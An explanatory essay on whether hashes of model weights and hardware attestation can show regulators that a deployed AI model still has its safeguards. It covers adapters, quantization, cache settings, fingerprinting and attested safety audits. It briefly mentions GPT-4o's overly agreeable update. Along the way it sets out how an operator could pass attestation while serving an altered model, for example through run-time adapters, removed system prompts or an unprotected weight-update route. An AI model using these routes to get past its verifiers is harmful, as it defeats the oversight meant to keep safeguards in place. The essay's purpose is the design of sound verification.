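# Why weight hashes cannot tell a safe fine-tune from one that removes safeguards

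## What does a hash of a model's weights prove?

A weight hash is a short fingerprint of the file that stores a trained AI model. Some processors can sign a report containing this fingerprint, which lets outsiders check which model a company's machines have loaded. Interest in the idea comes partly from AI regulation. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that hardware could give governments and auditors trustworthy evidence about how developers train and run their models, while keeping the weights private. They add that firms or states that can check one another have less reason to race ahead for fear that a rival is breaking the rules.

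A language model consists of a fairly short program and a long list of numbers, called weights, that the model learns in training. The largest models have up to a few trillion weights. During training, an algorithm feeds text to the model, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer saves the weights. One exact saved set of weights is called a checkpoint.

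Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, for instance to make it better at customer support. It produces a new checkpoint, often called "a fine-tune". A variant that uses fewer computing resources leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. In the common type known as LoRA, the model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, the adapter adds about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W.

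Developers also use training to give a model safeguards, such as refusing requests for help with a weapon. The refusals come from the model's weights rather than from a rule written in code, so anyone who can train the model further can also train them away.

Suppose a regulator has tested a model and found that it refuses dangerous requests. The company that runs the model, the operator, controls both the weights and the machines and could retrain the model the next day. The regulator is the verifier, the outside party who wants evidence that the model in service still has its safeguards. It may have no right to see the weights, which are a trade secret. It could question the model, but Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that output alone is an unreliable guide to which model produced it, so a fingerprint looks like a better tool.

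### From the weight file to a signed report

A hash function such as SHA-256 takes a file of any length and returns 256 bits. The same file always gives the same result. Changing one bit of the file flips roughly half of the output bits in an unpredictable pattern. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so 256 bits are enough to identify hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

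By itself the hash is just a number, and an operator could copy it from anywhere. To tie it to a running machine, the verifier relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that shields a computation from the machine's own owner. The manufacturer equips the chip with a secret signing key. With that key the chip signs a report on what it has loaded, and this procedure is attestation. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, sketches how it would work for a secret model behind an open-source server program:

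1. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine, which is a whole operating system running inside a TEE. The processor hashes the machine's initial memory. This hash is the launch measurement.
2. The server program inside the virtual machine reads the weight file and hashes it.
3. The program places the weight hash in a part of the attestation evidence that software is allowed to fill.
4. The processor signs the evidence, and the operator passes it to the verifier.
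5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the software measurements and the weight hash with the values it expects.

One more ingredient keeps the report current. In Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the verifier first sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and the signed statement has the form

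σ = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

where the signing key never leaves the hardware. Without the nonce, an operator could retrain the model on Tuesday and keep handing out Monday's report.

In steps 2 and 3, the processor's signature covers the server program directly but covers the weights only through that program. Imamura says explicitly that the verifier can believe the weight hash because it has already checked the code that computed it. If a verifier approved a server program without reading it, and the program printed an approved hash while loading a different file, all the cryptographic checks would still pass.

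*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which attestation covers the virtual machine's image and its software containers. The weights are downloaded separately. At startup, a loader checks them against known hashes, along with the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model reads). Here too, software connects the weights to the hardware's signature.

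### The GPU's own report

Nearly all of a large model's arithmetic happens on accelerators, mostly GPUs. Recent NVIDIA GPUs produce their own attestation reports, but by default these reports do not cover the weights.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed NVIDIA's largely undocumented scheme by intercepting traffic between the driver and an H100 GPU. The GPU's report has 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component such as firmware or configuration, plus a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Checking software compares the records with lists of good values that NVIDIA publishes. The user runs this check before switching the GPU into its ready state, when no model has yet reached its memory, which also suggests that the report doesn't cover model weights. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties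 of generative models, likewise says the H100 measures the boot ROM, the firmware and the confidential-computing mode.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, on this newer generation of GPUs, a remote party combines a CPU report on the virtual machine with a GPU report. The hardware also prevents the host from reading or altering the weights while they are in GPU memory. This protects whatever weights the operator loaded, but it does not measure them or add a hash of them to either report.

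### What a match proves

When every check passes, the verifier knows that the machine loaded a file identical, bit for bit, to the one with the expected hash. If the regulator tested that file last month, then the weights it tested are the weights in the machine, along with whatever safeguards training had put into them. For an operator who never changes the model, this is close to what the verifier wanted. (If the hashes differ, the verifier learns that the file is a different one and nothing about whether it is safe.)

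The result depends on several conditions, one of which is sound hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists as guarantees that the root key has not leaked and that the hardware measures and signs correctly. However, Imamura cites an attack, TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted attestation keys from current processors with equipment costing under a thousand dollars.

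A hash match is informative only if the verifier knows what the expected hash represents. If the model is public, the verifier can download it and compute the hash. If the model is secret, the verifier gets the expected hash from the developer, and a match shows only that "something with this digest is running", as Imamura puts it. Imamura credits this point to Sadeghi and Stüble, who observed in 2004 that a program's hash identifies it without guaranteeing anything about its behaviour. As one remedy, Imamura proposes running a benchmark on the secret weights inside a TEE and signing the score together with the weight hash. A match then connects the running model to a test result, and is about as informative as that test.

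Hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU takes several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025). Servers therefore hash rarely; Duddu and He do it once at startup and reuse the result for every later answer. After hashing, the weights move from CPU memory to the GPU, and Spoczynski and Melara point out that something could alter the weights before they are used. They propose hashing on the GPU itself, although the full hardware-attested version depends on a forthcoming Intel feature for linking GPUs to the TEE.

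A long-running server widens that gap if it can accept new weights while it runs. SGLang, a serving program, has a route for updating weights, which the operator is supposed to protect with an administrator password. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that the inference company NEAR AI never set one, and that in November 2026 an attacker reached one of the program's administrative routes and ran malicious code inside the TEE. Miller describes this as a flaw in the software and says the TEE worked as intended. A verifier can therefore rely on a startup hash only if the attested code cannot replace the weights afterwards, or hashes them again when it does.

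Somebody has to read that code closely enough to know. Volunteer reviewers flagged NEAR AI's unprotected routes as early as August but missed the two steps the attacker used. Miller found only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 audit of a component that several providers share.

Finally, the attested machine has to be the one that produces the answers, because a report on one machine is no evidence about another. Phala, a company that runs only TEE-based inference, suffered a breach of a server that was running in a developer bypass mode, outside the protection its customers were paying for. Duddu and He tie each answer to the model by signing a hash of the output together with the inputs and the weight measurement. A weight hash alone does not provide this link.

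### What the hash leaves out

Some safeguards are outside the model's weights. A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's message, and it may include instructions to decline certain topics. An output filter is a separate program, often a second model, that checks each answer before the user sees it. An operator can delete the system prompt or switch off the filter without changing the weight file, so the hash will still match even though the service is less safe than the one the regulator tested.

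An operator might also serve a model with weakened refusals behind a strict filter, and users might notice little difference. The verifier has to decide in its rules whether this counts as safeguard removal. A verifier who worries that the weights will later run elsewhere without a filter has good reason to care about the refusals in the weights themselves.

Adapters are the most awkward omission, because they change the model's behaviour much as fine-tuning does. An operator can add the product BA to W and save the sum, which gives a new weight file and a new hash, or load the adapter at run time alongside the unchanged original file. In the second case the hash of the main file still matches, although the running model is a fine-tune, possibly one trained to drop its refusals. Spoczynski and Melara say that adapters need their own measurement methods, which check the base model and the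 added parameters and bind the two together. In their assessment, current attestation systems cannot cover a changing combination of models, adapters and prompt templates while still letting a verifier check each part efficiently.

The serving code matters for the same reason, since it determines which adapter is applied and what text reaches the model. Measuring the code at launch helps, but the measurement may be incomplete. Imamura notes that a program can use a shared library installed in its environment, and that this library can change without changing the program's hash.

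None of these gaps is inherent in attestation. Duddu and He close most of them in a prototype on an H100, using models of seven to nine billion parameters. They train adapters that make the models resist leaking private data. Their model measurement covers the base and the adapter together, and the hash for each answer includes the system prompt. Two other models, one that looks for leaks in the output and one that rewrites offending passages, have separate signed statements. But the designer has to add each item, so a verifier who sees "weights attested" on a product sheet should ask which items the measurement includes.

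### What companies sign and attest today

Signing is the more mature practice. In April 2025 Google, working with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), released the first stable version of a library for signing models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains the accompanying format, OpenSSF Model Signing. The publisher lists every file of the model, including weights, configuration and tokenizer, with its hash, then digitally signs the whole list. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog this way since March 2025.

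A valid signature shows who published the model and that nobody has altered it since. It is useful against tampering between developer and user, which is the danger Google had in mind. It does little for the regulator, because a signature on a download does not show what an operator's machine is running, and an operator who removes a model's safeguards can sign the result with a valid key of its own.

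Attested inference, where a service proves what it runs while it answers, is newer and less widely available. In September 2026 *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four large vendors, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, offered it through their ordinary model interfaces, although the hardware was ready. Microsoft had gone further. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an Azure service whose public attestation policy names the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt. That is closer than most services come to what the regulator needs. Cohere now sells confidential inference and, according to Kerner's *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026), plans to publish its full serving software so that auditors can examine it. By November OpenAI was testing private inference, according to Miller, and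 smaller firms such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sold it.

How much an outsider can check varies between systems. *OpenPcc* (2026), which compares several designs, notes that Apple publishes the software images its private cloud runs but only part of the source code, while Google and Anthropic had published neither images nor source code for theirs. Apple and Google also control the root of trust for the hardware in the services they run. A customer may accept that arrangement, but a regulator whose only concern is the operator has less reason to accept it.

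The purpose of these products explains some of the gaps. Most of them exist to keep a customer's prompts from the operator, so they mainly attest to code that will not store or leak data. Others protect the weights from the customer. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* presents the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for releasing a secret model only to an approved serving program on the customer's machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the format's public demonstration used synthetic evidence in place of real chips. Both approaches are designed for confidentiality, and a retrained model would be as confidential as the original.

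Anthropic is also working on cryptographic proofs that would let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. These would be stronger evidence of which weights produced a response than a hash taken at startup. The verifier would still need another way to find out whether the committed model refuses the requests it should.

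## Why does a changed hash say nothing about the kind of change?

Suppose the regulator has put the tested model's hash on an approved list. A few weeks later, the operator's machine truthfully reports a hash that is not on the list, and the operator says it has fine-tuned the model for customer support. That may be true, but the regulator would also see an unlisted hash if the operator had trained away the model's refusals, so the report doesn't help the regulator decide whether to believe the explanation.

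Hash functions are deliberately designed so that similar files don't have similar hashes. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015), the US government standard that specifies SHA-256, describes hashes as a way to detect whether a message has changed since someone computed its hash. For this to work, even the smallest change must alter the hash. And if similar files had similar hashes, a forger could adjust a fake file little by little until its hash matched the real file's.

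### One bit or billions

Many models store their weights in BF16, a format with 16 bits per number: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. In BF16 the number 0.5 is

0 01111110 0000000

and the next larger number the format can express is 0.5 × (1 + 1/128) = 0.50390625, which is

0 01111110 0000001.

If one weight in a model with eight billion weights changes from the first value to the second, one bit out of 128 billion flips, and anyone is very unlikely to notice a difference in the model's answers. The number of bits that flip in the SHA-256 hash behaves like the number of heads in 256 coin tosses. It averages 128, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8, so it almost always falls between 104 and 152.

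Fine-tuning the same model at length on harmful data moves most of the weights and changes billions of bits in the file, but the number of flipped bits in the hash is again about 128, with the same spread. A verifier who counts the differences between the old and new hashes therefore learns nothing about how much the files differ, let alone which behaviour changed.

### What an unlisted hash does to the odds

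The point can be put as a piece of probability. Write R for a fine-tune that removes safeguards, S for one that leaves them intact, and h for the unlisted hash in the report. Bayes' rule gives

P(R | h) / P(S | h) = [P(h | R) / P(h | S)] × [P(R) / P(S)].

The last fraction is the odds before anyone looks at the hash, and the fraction in square brackets is how much the hash should shift them. A verifier who does not have the new weights cannot predict their hash, and each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible values is equally likely whether or not the safeguards survived. The bracketed fraction is therefore 1, and the odds do not change. If 1 in 1,000 fine-tunes removes safeguards, the chance that this one did is still 1 in 1,000 after the verifier has seen the hash.

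The regulator has learned that the file changed. Say it had been 90% confident that the operator was still running the approved model. The chance that safeguards had been removed was then 10% of 1 in 1,000, the rate for fine-tunes in general, or 1 in 10,000. The unlisted hash raises this chance to 1 in 1,000, but no higher.

That rate is invented for the example. A real one would depend on who does the fine-tuning and why, and on the approval rules. If operators could get a safe fine-tune onto the approved list quickly and cheaply, most honest ones would do so, and the fine-tunes still unlisted would deserve more suspicion. But that suspicion would be based on knowledge about operators, and it would apply equally to every unlisted hash.

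The same reasoning applies to any rule that accepts or rejects models by their hashes. If ten of 10,000 unlisted fine-tunes have lost their safeguards, a regulator who rejects all 10,000 catches the ten but blocks 9,990 safe models. Rejecting only those whose hash starts with the bit 1 would catch about five and block about 4,995. A rule that rejects a fraction q of the possible hash values catches, on average, a fraction q of the removals and blocks the same fraction of the safe fine-tunes. Training a classifier on thousands of labelled hashes would not improve on this, because there is no pattern to learn.

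This argument assumes that SHA-256 output looks random to anyone who lacks the input. Nobody has proved this, but no published attack comes close to revealing a property such as "refuses dangerous requests" from a hash. The assumption fails in one ordinary case, when the verifier already has a copy of the suspect file and can hash it for comparison.

### Harmless changes that alter the hash

A regulator that accepted those odds and treated every changed hash as a sign of removed safeguards would get many false alarms.

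Saving a model file again can change its hash. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) explains that files in the widely used safetensors format begin with a header giving the name, number format, shape and position of each block of weights. Storing the blocks in a different order changes the hash but none of the weights. Converting a Llama-type model to GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, also rearranges the rows of some matrices. The software that runs the converted file expects the new order, so the model still computes the same thing.

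Operators also round weights to fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three versions of a model with 501 billion weights. The BF16 original takes up 934 GiB. The 8-bit version is half that size. To make it, the company divided the weights in each row of a matrix by a common scale factor and rounded the results to the nearest value that eight bits can express, without any training. The third version, with most weights in four bits, takes up about 274 GiB. On the company's own safety tests, the three versions refused or redirected 88.9%, 89.7% and 88.5% of harmful requests, respectively. Rounding may have changed nearly every weight slightly, but these rates hardly changed.

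Rounding can also make a model refuse much less often. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models of up to about seven billion weights at various levels of rounding. The milder formats, with roughly five to eight bits per weight, shifted refusal rates by less than three percentage points. With two common 4-bit methods, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points in seven of eleven checkpoints, though nobody had set out to remove safeguards and the quality of ordinary text held steady or improved. These models were small and Reflection AI's is large, so the results don't conflict, but a regulator who sees only a new hash can't tell which kind of rounding took place.

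Repeating a training run changes the hash too. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. In BF16, the representable numbers just above 256 are two apart, so adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. The same thing happens at higher precision, in later digits. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which they combine the results can vary from run to run.

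Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, trained a small network 1,000 times to classify scientific papers. Only the order of additions in one operation varied between runs. They got 1,000 different sets of weights, all with a similar final error. For language models, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, say that someone who follows a published recipe exactly will end up with slightly different weights, unless the software forces every sum into a fixed order, as theirs does. The differences can also become large. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to vastly different final models. A similar average error is therefore weaker evidence about refusals than Reflection AI's direct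 tests. The hash changes whether the runs drift apart a little or a lot, because a difference of one bit is enough to change it.

### Lists of bad hashes

A regulator could also list the hashes of models known to have lost their safeguards. In this case, the verifier has the suspect file. A match is conclusive, and it would catch an operator who downloads a well-known "uncensored" model and runs it unchanged.

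The list catches only exact copies. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, note that cryptographic hashes stop being useful for tracing a model after any change to its weights. Any of the harmless operations above would give a bad model a hash that isn't on the list, and so would one more step of training. Adding variants to the list as they turn up is hopeless because there are far too many. Flipping or not flipping the last bit of each of just 300 weights, out of billions, allows 2³⁰⁰ different files. Practically all of them would have different hashes, and there is no reason to expect any of them to behave noticeably differently from the original. The list would also miss any model whose safeguards someone removed privately, because its hash would never be added.

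### Fingerprints that measure closeness

Hashes destroy resemblance, so an obvious remedy is a fingerprint that preserves it. Researchers have built several, mainly to settle disputes about who copied whose model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads about half a million weights from each type of matrix, at the same positions in every model, and computes the cosine between two models' samples. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike a hash, this fingerprint still matches after rounding. A copy of Mistral-7B rounded to about four bits scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

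The tool measures ancestry, though. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, fine-tunes of one base model typically have cosines of 0.99 or more with each other. They also cite an earlier finding that the direction of a model's weights barely changes under reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of teaching a model to refuse. If training a model to refuse leaves the score near 1, removing its refusals probably does too. A customer-support model and one with its safeguards removed would then both be correctly identified as close relatives of the approved model. None of the tool's eight possible verdicts, which include "exact copy", "quantized copy", "fine-tune" and "no match", describes a model's behaviour.

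Thakur and Khoury's method multiplies together the matrices that lead into and out of each block of the network, subtracts the part of the product that all trained models have in common, and compares what remains. On small GPT-2-type models, the resulting similarity score perfectly separated a model's descendants from models that shared no weights with it. The unrelated group included distilled models, which start from fresh weights and learn to imitate another model's outputs. A distilled model can behave much like its teacher and still score near zero. Neither a high nor a low score indicates whether a model's safeguards are intact.

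A more detailed fingerprint than a hash might better distinguish models with the same base. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) finds that existing fingerprints do not capture both broad family relations and the small differences among such models, and proposes one that detects the amount of fine-tuning data and the training method. Subtracting the base model's weights first also helps, since Bin Adil and Aamir report that different training runs change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. A verifier could use this to recognise a lightly altered copy of a known bad fine-tune, which would partly fix the weakness of bad-hash lists. But a new run that removes safeguards using other data might change the weights in a new direction and look like any other fine-tune. These methods also don't show that a small enough change is safe, a proposal that needs to be examined separately.

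### Which file, how it came about, how it behaves

Much of the confusion about weight hashes comes from mixing up three questions: which file this is, how the developer made it, and how it behaves. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) give examples of all three in *Atlas*, an Intel Labs framework for tracking models from data to deployment. They ask whether a user has the intended model, whether a contractor followed the specified training procedure, and whether anyone can trust the evaluation. A hash is an extremely reliable way to answer the first question.

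Training records also contain hashes, but matching hashes confirm that nobody has altered the records, not that the operator carried out the training honestly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system for auditing fine-tuning that checks the two separately. To check the training itself, the system recomputes parts of it inside a TEE and compares the results with the records. It allows for small rounding differences, which would make a hash comparison fail for the reasons above.

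Knowing how a model was made does not establish how it behaves. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, list the removal of safety training among the manipulations that are hard to detect when only the final model is released. They propose cryptographic proofs that an update had a declared form, for example that it changed only a limited number of weights, but they state that such a proof does not guarantee benign behaviour and that safety tests remain necessary.

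Besides system prompts and adapters, cache settings can change how a model behaves when its weight file stays the same. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for the text so far in a cache, and operators can round these values to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma-2-9B refused 99.0% of 520 harmful prompts with a full-precision cache, 98.8% with a 4-bit cache and 8.1% with a 2-bit cache. The weight file had the same hash in all three cases. A regulator who ties a test result to a weight hash therefore also needs to record the cache setting used in the test and check that the operator's server uses the same one.

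## Can approved models be listed one by one?

Because a hash identifies a file so reliably, a regulator can attach a judgement to it. The regulator tests a checkpoint, signs its hash if the results are good, and requires the operator's machines to run only checkpoints with such a signature. This doesn't rule out fine-tunes, but each one needs its own test and its own entry on the list. The procedure has four steps:

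1. The operator submits a checkpoint, and an approver tests whether it refuses dangerous requests.
2. If it passes, the approver signs a statement that contains the weight hash, the tests and the date.
3. Before a machine loads a model, attested software hashes the weight file and looks for a matching statement. If there is none, the software stops.
4. If someone later finds a fault in the model, the approver withdraws the statement.

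All the knowledge about safety comes from step 1, and the hash only carries the result to the machine. Step 4 is harder than it looks, because a digital signature stays valid after the signer withdraws its approval. Either the machines must regularly fetch a current list, or each approval must expire after a few weeks.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a short list of approved models. An agency that uses a model to assess grant applications signs a manifest with the approved hashes of the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the serving software. It puts the manifest in a public log when it adopts the policy, and an independent verifier compares attestation reports with the manifest. The agency can't later claim that it had approved a different model. One entry is enough because the agency wants the same system to assess every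 application. A company that fine-tunes models for thousands of customers would need a much longer list.

### The same argument about ordinary software

Computer security researchers had this argument about ordinary PCs more than twenty years ago. An industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, had specified a small chip that records what a computer loads as it starts. Each program hashes the next one before launching it, and the chip updates a register by the rule

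new value = SHA-1(old value, hash of the next program),

where SHA-1 is an older hash function. The final value depends on every program in the chain. The chip can sign it for a remote party, such as a bank or a film distributor, which compares it with the values it trusts.

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble objected that the remote party would have to judge every operating system at every patch level. In practice it would approve a few mainstream configurations and shut out users of Linux or other less common software, however secure their machines were. Installing a security patch could also lock users out of their own files, because the chip could encrypt data so that only one exact configuration could read it.

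Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) pointed out in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that patches quickly multiply the versions of a program. Users may install any subset of the available patches, so 20 independent patches allow 2²⁰, or about a million, versions. A list of approved versions would always be out of date, and users might even put off a security patch because the patched version wasn't on the list yet.

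These objections are weaker when there are few versions. In *Property Attestation*, a 2004 IBM report, Poritz, Schunter and colleagues considered hash lists practical for a company network where every machine has one of a few stable configurations. An AI operator that serves three models and updates them every few months is in much the same position, so an approved list could work well there.

### Certifying a property

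Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that the remote party should ask whether a machine has a certain property, such as keeping programs isolated from one another. A third party that both sides trust evaluates a configuration S and signs a certificate that S has the property P. The machine's trusted hardware or software checks that its current configuration is S, and then reports only that P holds. After an update, the third party certifies the new configuration, while the remote party's rule stays the same. Encrypted data also stays accessible after an update, because the machine can transfer its keys to any new configuration certified for the same property.

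Somebody still has to evaluate each configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble did not cover how to do this in their paper, and they admitted that determining or comparing properties is "difficult, if not impossible" in practice. They hoped that proof-carrying code, software that comes with a checkable proof about its behaviour, might eventually help with some properties. Poritz and colleagues had a similar design, in which a separate server translates a machine's hashes into properties, but it also relied on outside certifiers to do the evaluation.

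Haldar and colleagues proposed semantic remote attestation, in which the machine examines an application's behaviour directly. A trusted version of the Java virtual machine (the software that runs Java programs) monitors or tests the application and reports the result. The remote party needs to recognise the hash of the virtual machine and everything beneath it, but the application can be any version.

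The researchers built two examples. In the first, the virtual machine monitored a file-sharing program's outgoing messages and checked that the program gave its true network address and offered only files it had. Exchanging 5,000 messages took about ten seconds with or without these checks. In the second, a server that distributed calculations to volunteers' computers sent each computer a set of arithmetic tests. The virtual machine ran the tests and returned signed results. They had no trusted hardware, so the signatures in the prototype started from the operating system.

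Bechtold compared the two proposals in *Property-based Remote Attestation* in early 2005, and thought the one with certificates would be easier to implement and would suit more applications. Later work mostly developed that approach. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, by Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, set out a full protocol for it in 2006. A machine proves that it has a certificate for its configuration without revealing the configuration, and also proves that the configuration is not on a list of withdrawn ones. The protocol was provably secure under standard assumptions, but how to derive complex properties automatically remained an open question. Following common practice, the certifier would be liable for deliberate misconduct but not for weaknesses it had failed to notice.

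Two years later Chen, Löhr and colleagues, in *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party*, removed the certifier. The two sides agree on a list of acceptable configurations, cs₁ to csₙ, each written as a number. The chip takes the machine's real configuration cs, picks a secret random number r, and signs

C = g^cs × h^r (mod P),

where g, h and P are public. The random factor hides cs. Anyone can now divide C by g^cs₁, by g^cs₂ and so on, which gives one number for each entry on the list. If the real configuration is the fifth entry, the fifth number is simply h^r, and the machine knows the exponent r. It doesn't know such an exponent for the other numbers. With a technique called a ring signature, it proves that it knows the exponent for at least one of them without revealing which.

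An AI operator could use this method to prove that it is running one of 500 approved fine-tunes without revealing which customer's model it is. But the proof would also be valid for a model that the approver had listed by mistake.

### Are fine-tunes like patches?

The comparison with patches holds for the number of versions, especially with adapters. If an operator has 20 adapters for one base model and can load any subset of them, there are again about a million possible models. Testing each adapter separately doesn't show how the model behaves with several loaded, because their changes to the weights add up.

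Fine-tunes are more expensive to approve, per user, than software patches. A software company writes a patch once for millions of machines, so a careful evaluation costs very little per user. A fine-tune for one firm's customer support may have a single customer, who would have to bear the whole cost of approval. Small firms would then face the danger Sadeghi and Stüble saw for Linux, because an approver with limited staff would deal with the most popular models first and everyone else would wait. A reviewer can also read a patch's source code, whereas the change in a model's weights is a long list of numbers, and whether anyone can interpret it is a separate problem.

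Models are easier to test than operating systems. Checking that an operating system isolates its programs requires a detailed study of that particular system, but every fine-tune of a chat model takes text and returns text, so an approver can put the same dangerous requests to all of them and count the refusals. A program can do most of this testing. The refusal rate on a given set of requests doesn't establish that a model is safe in general.

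### Running the tests inside the hardware

If a program can do the testing, the operator's own protected hardware can run it. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, brought property attestation to machine learning in this way. Their software loads a model and a test set into a trusted execution environment, measures the accuracy, and produces the statement

Sign(Hash(model), Hash(test set), accuracy).

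A verifier doesn't need to see the model or the test set, but it does need a reason to think the test set is good. Duddu and colleagues relied on a certificate from an outside body for this. Their models had only 12,000 to 15 million weights. *PAL*M*, from an overlapping group of researchers, extended the method to large language models on an H100 GPU. The extra hashing and signing added less than 11% to the running time of common operations, apparently compared with running them in protected hardware without the hashing and signing.

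*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete procedure for safety tests in which the model provider and the auditor don't trust each other. The provider wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep its questions secret so that the provider can't train the model on them. Each encrypts its material so that only the protected environment can decrypt it. The environment runs the auditor's program on the model in a sandbox, which prevents either side's code from interfering with the measurements. It then signs the score and the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and the result goes into a public log.

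When the provider serves the model, a protected environment hashes the weights and stops if they don't match the audited ones. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit score. A user who receives a harmful answer could show a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the audit.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to GPUs. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, rounded to four bits per weight so that it would fit in memory. They compared it with the 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

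| | Protected, 4-bit, CPU | Unprotected, 16-bit, GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for a CPU without protection. Adding protection more than doubled that, to about 48 times the GPU cost. Most of the overhead comes from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to reduce it to about five times. The results for PAL*M suggest that attestation itself adds little overhead.

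The design includes an optional first step in which the protected environment rounds the weights and certifies that the two hashes belong to the full and rounded versions of the same model. The provider could then serve the full model based on an audit of the rounded one. On toxic answers the two versions differed by about one prompt in 500, which supports the idea for this model and this test. But in Kadadekar's study some 4-bit methods removed a large share of a model's refusals, which is a reason not to rely on the idea elsewhere. An approver would do better to test the version that users will get.

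An attested audit also lets the approver approve one test program and a pass mark, then accept any checkpoint whose signed score is high enough. The list of model hashes then grows automatically, much as Haldar and colleagues' virtual machine accepted any version of a program that passed its tests. This answers much of the objection that there are too many models to list, provided the test program is good enough to stand in for a human approver.

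### A result belongs to one version

If an operator fine-tunes a base model that passed the test, the result may still be evidence about the new model, but only with an additional argument about what the fine-tuning did. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, separate two claims that a phrase like "this model is safe" combines. The first is that somebody tested a particular system and found it safe. The second is that the system people now use under the same name is the one that was tested.

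They call an identifier, such as a model name, stable if it leads to the same system in all the circumstances in which people want to rely on the test result, for instance on different days and in different countries. A safety claim is then "bound" to that system. Otherwise, the claim is "unbound". It may still be true of the system that was tested, but nobody can tell from the name whether they are using that system.

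In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model became excessively agreeable. The company reversed the change within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout. Researchers who had tested GPT-4o the week before could not tell whether their results still applied. Regulators had a similar problem after reports in December 2025 that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. It remained unclear which version had produced the images and which later replaced it.

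Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether model names identify systems any better when they include a date. For two months in 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names, 11,600 times each, and recorded the code OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and the least stable, GPT-4.1, returned 223. OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the code covers, so a new code may reflect different hardware or serving software rather than new weights.

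Attestation would establish what a list entry refers to for the parts it measures, but someone has to choose those parts. Measuring only the weights is not enough, because system prompts and cache settings matter too. If the measurement includes every detail of the servers, an approver might have to review something like GPT-4.1's 223 configurations in two months, most of them probably harmless. A sensible list would name only the parts that can affect refusals, but identifying those parts also takes testing.

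A fine-tuned model has new weights and is a different system, so the base model's test result doesn't cover it. An approver can either test the fine-tuned model or find independent reason to believe that this kind of fine-tuning leaves refusals intact.

### What testing every fine-tune would cost

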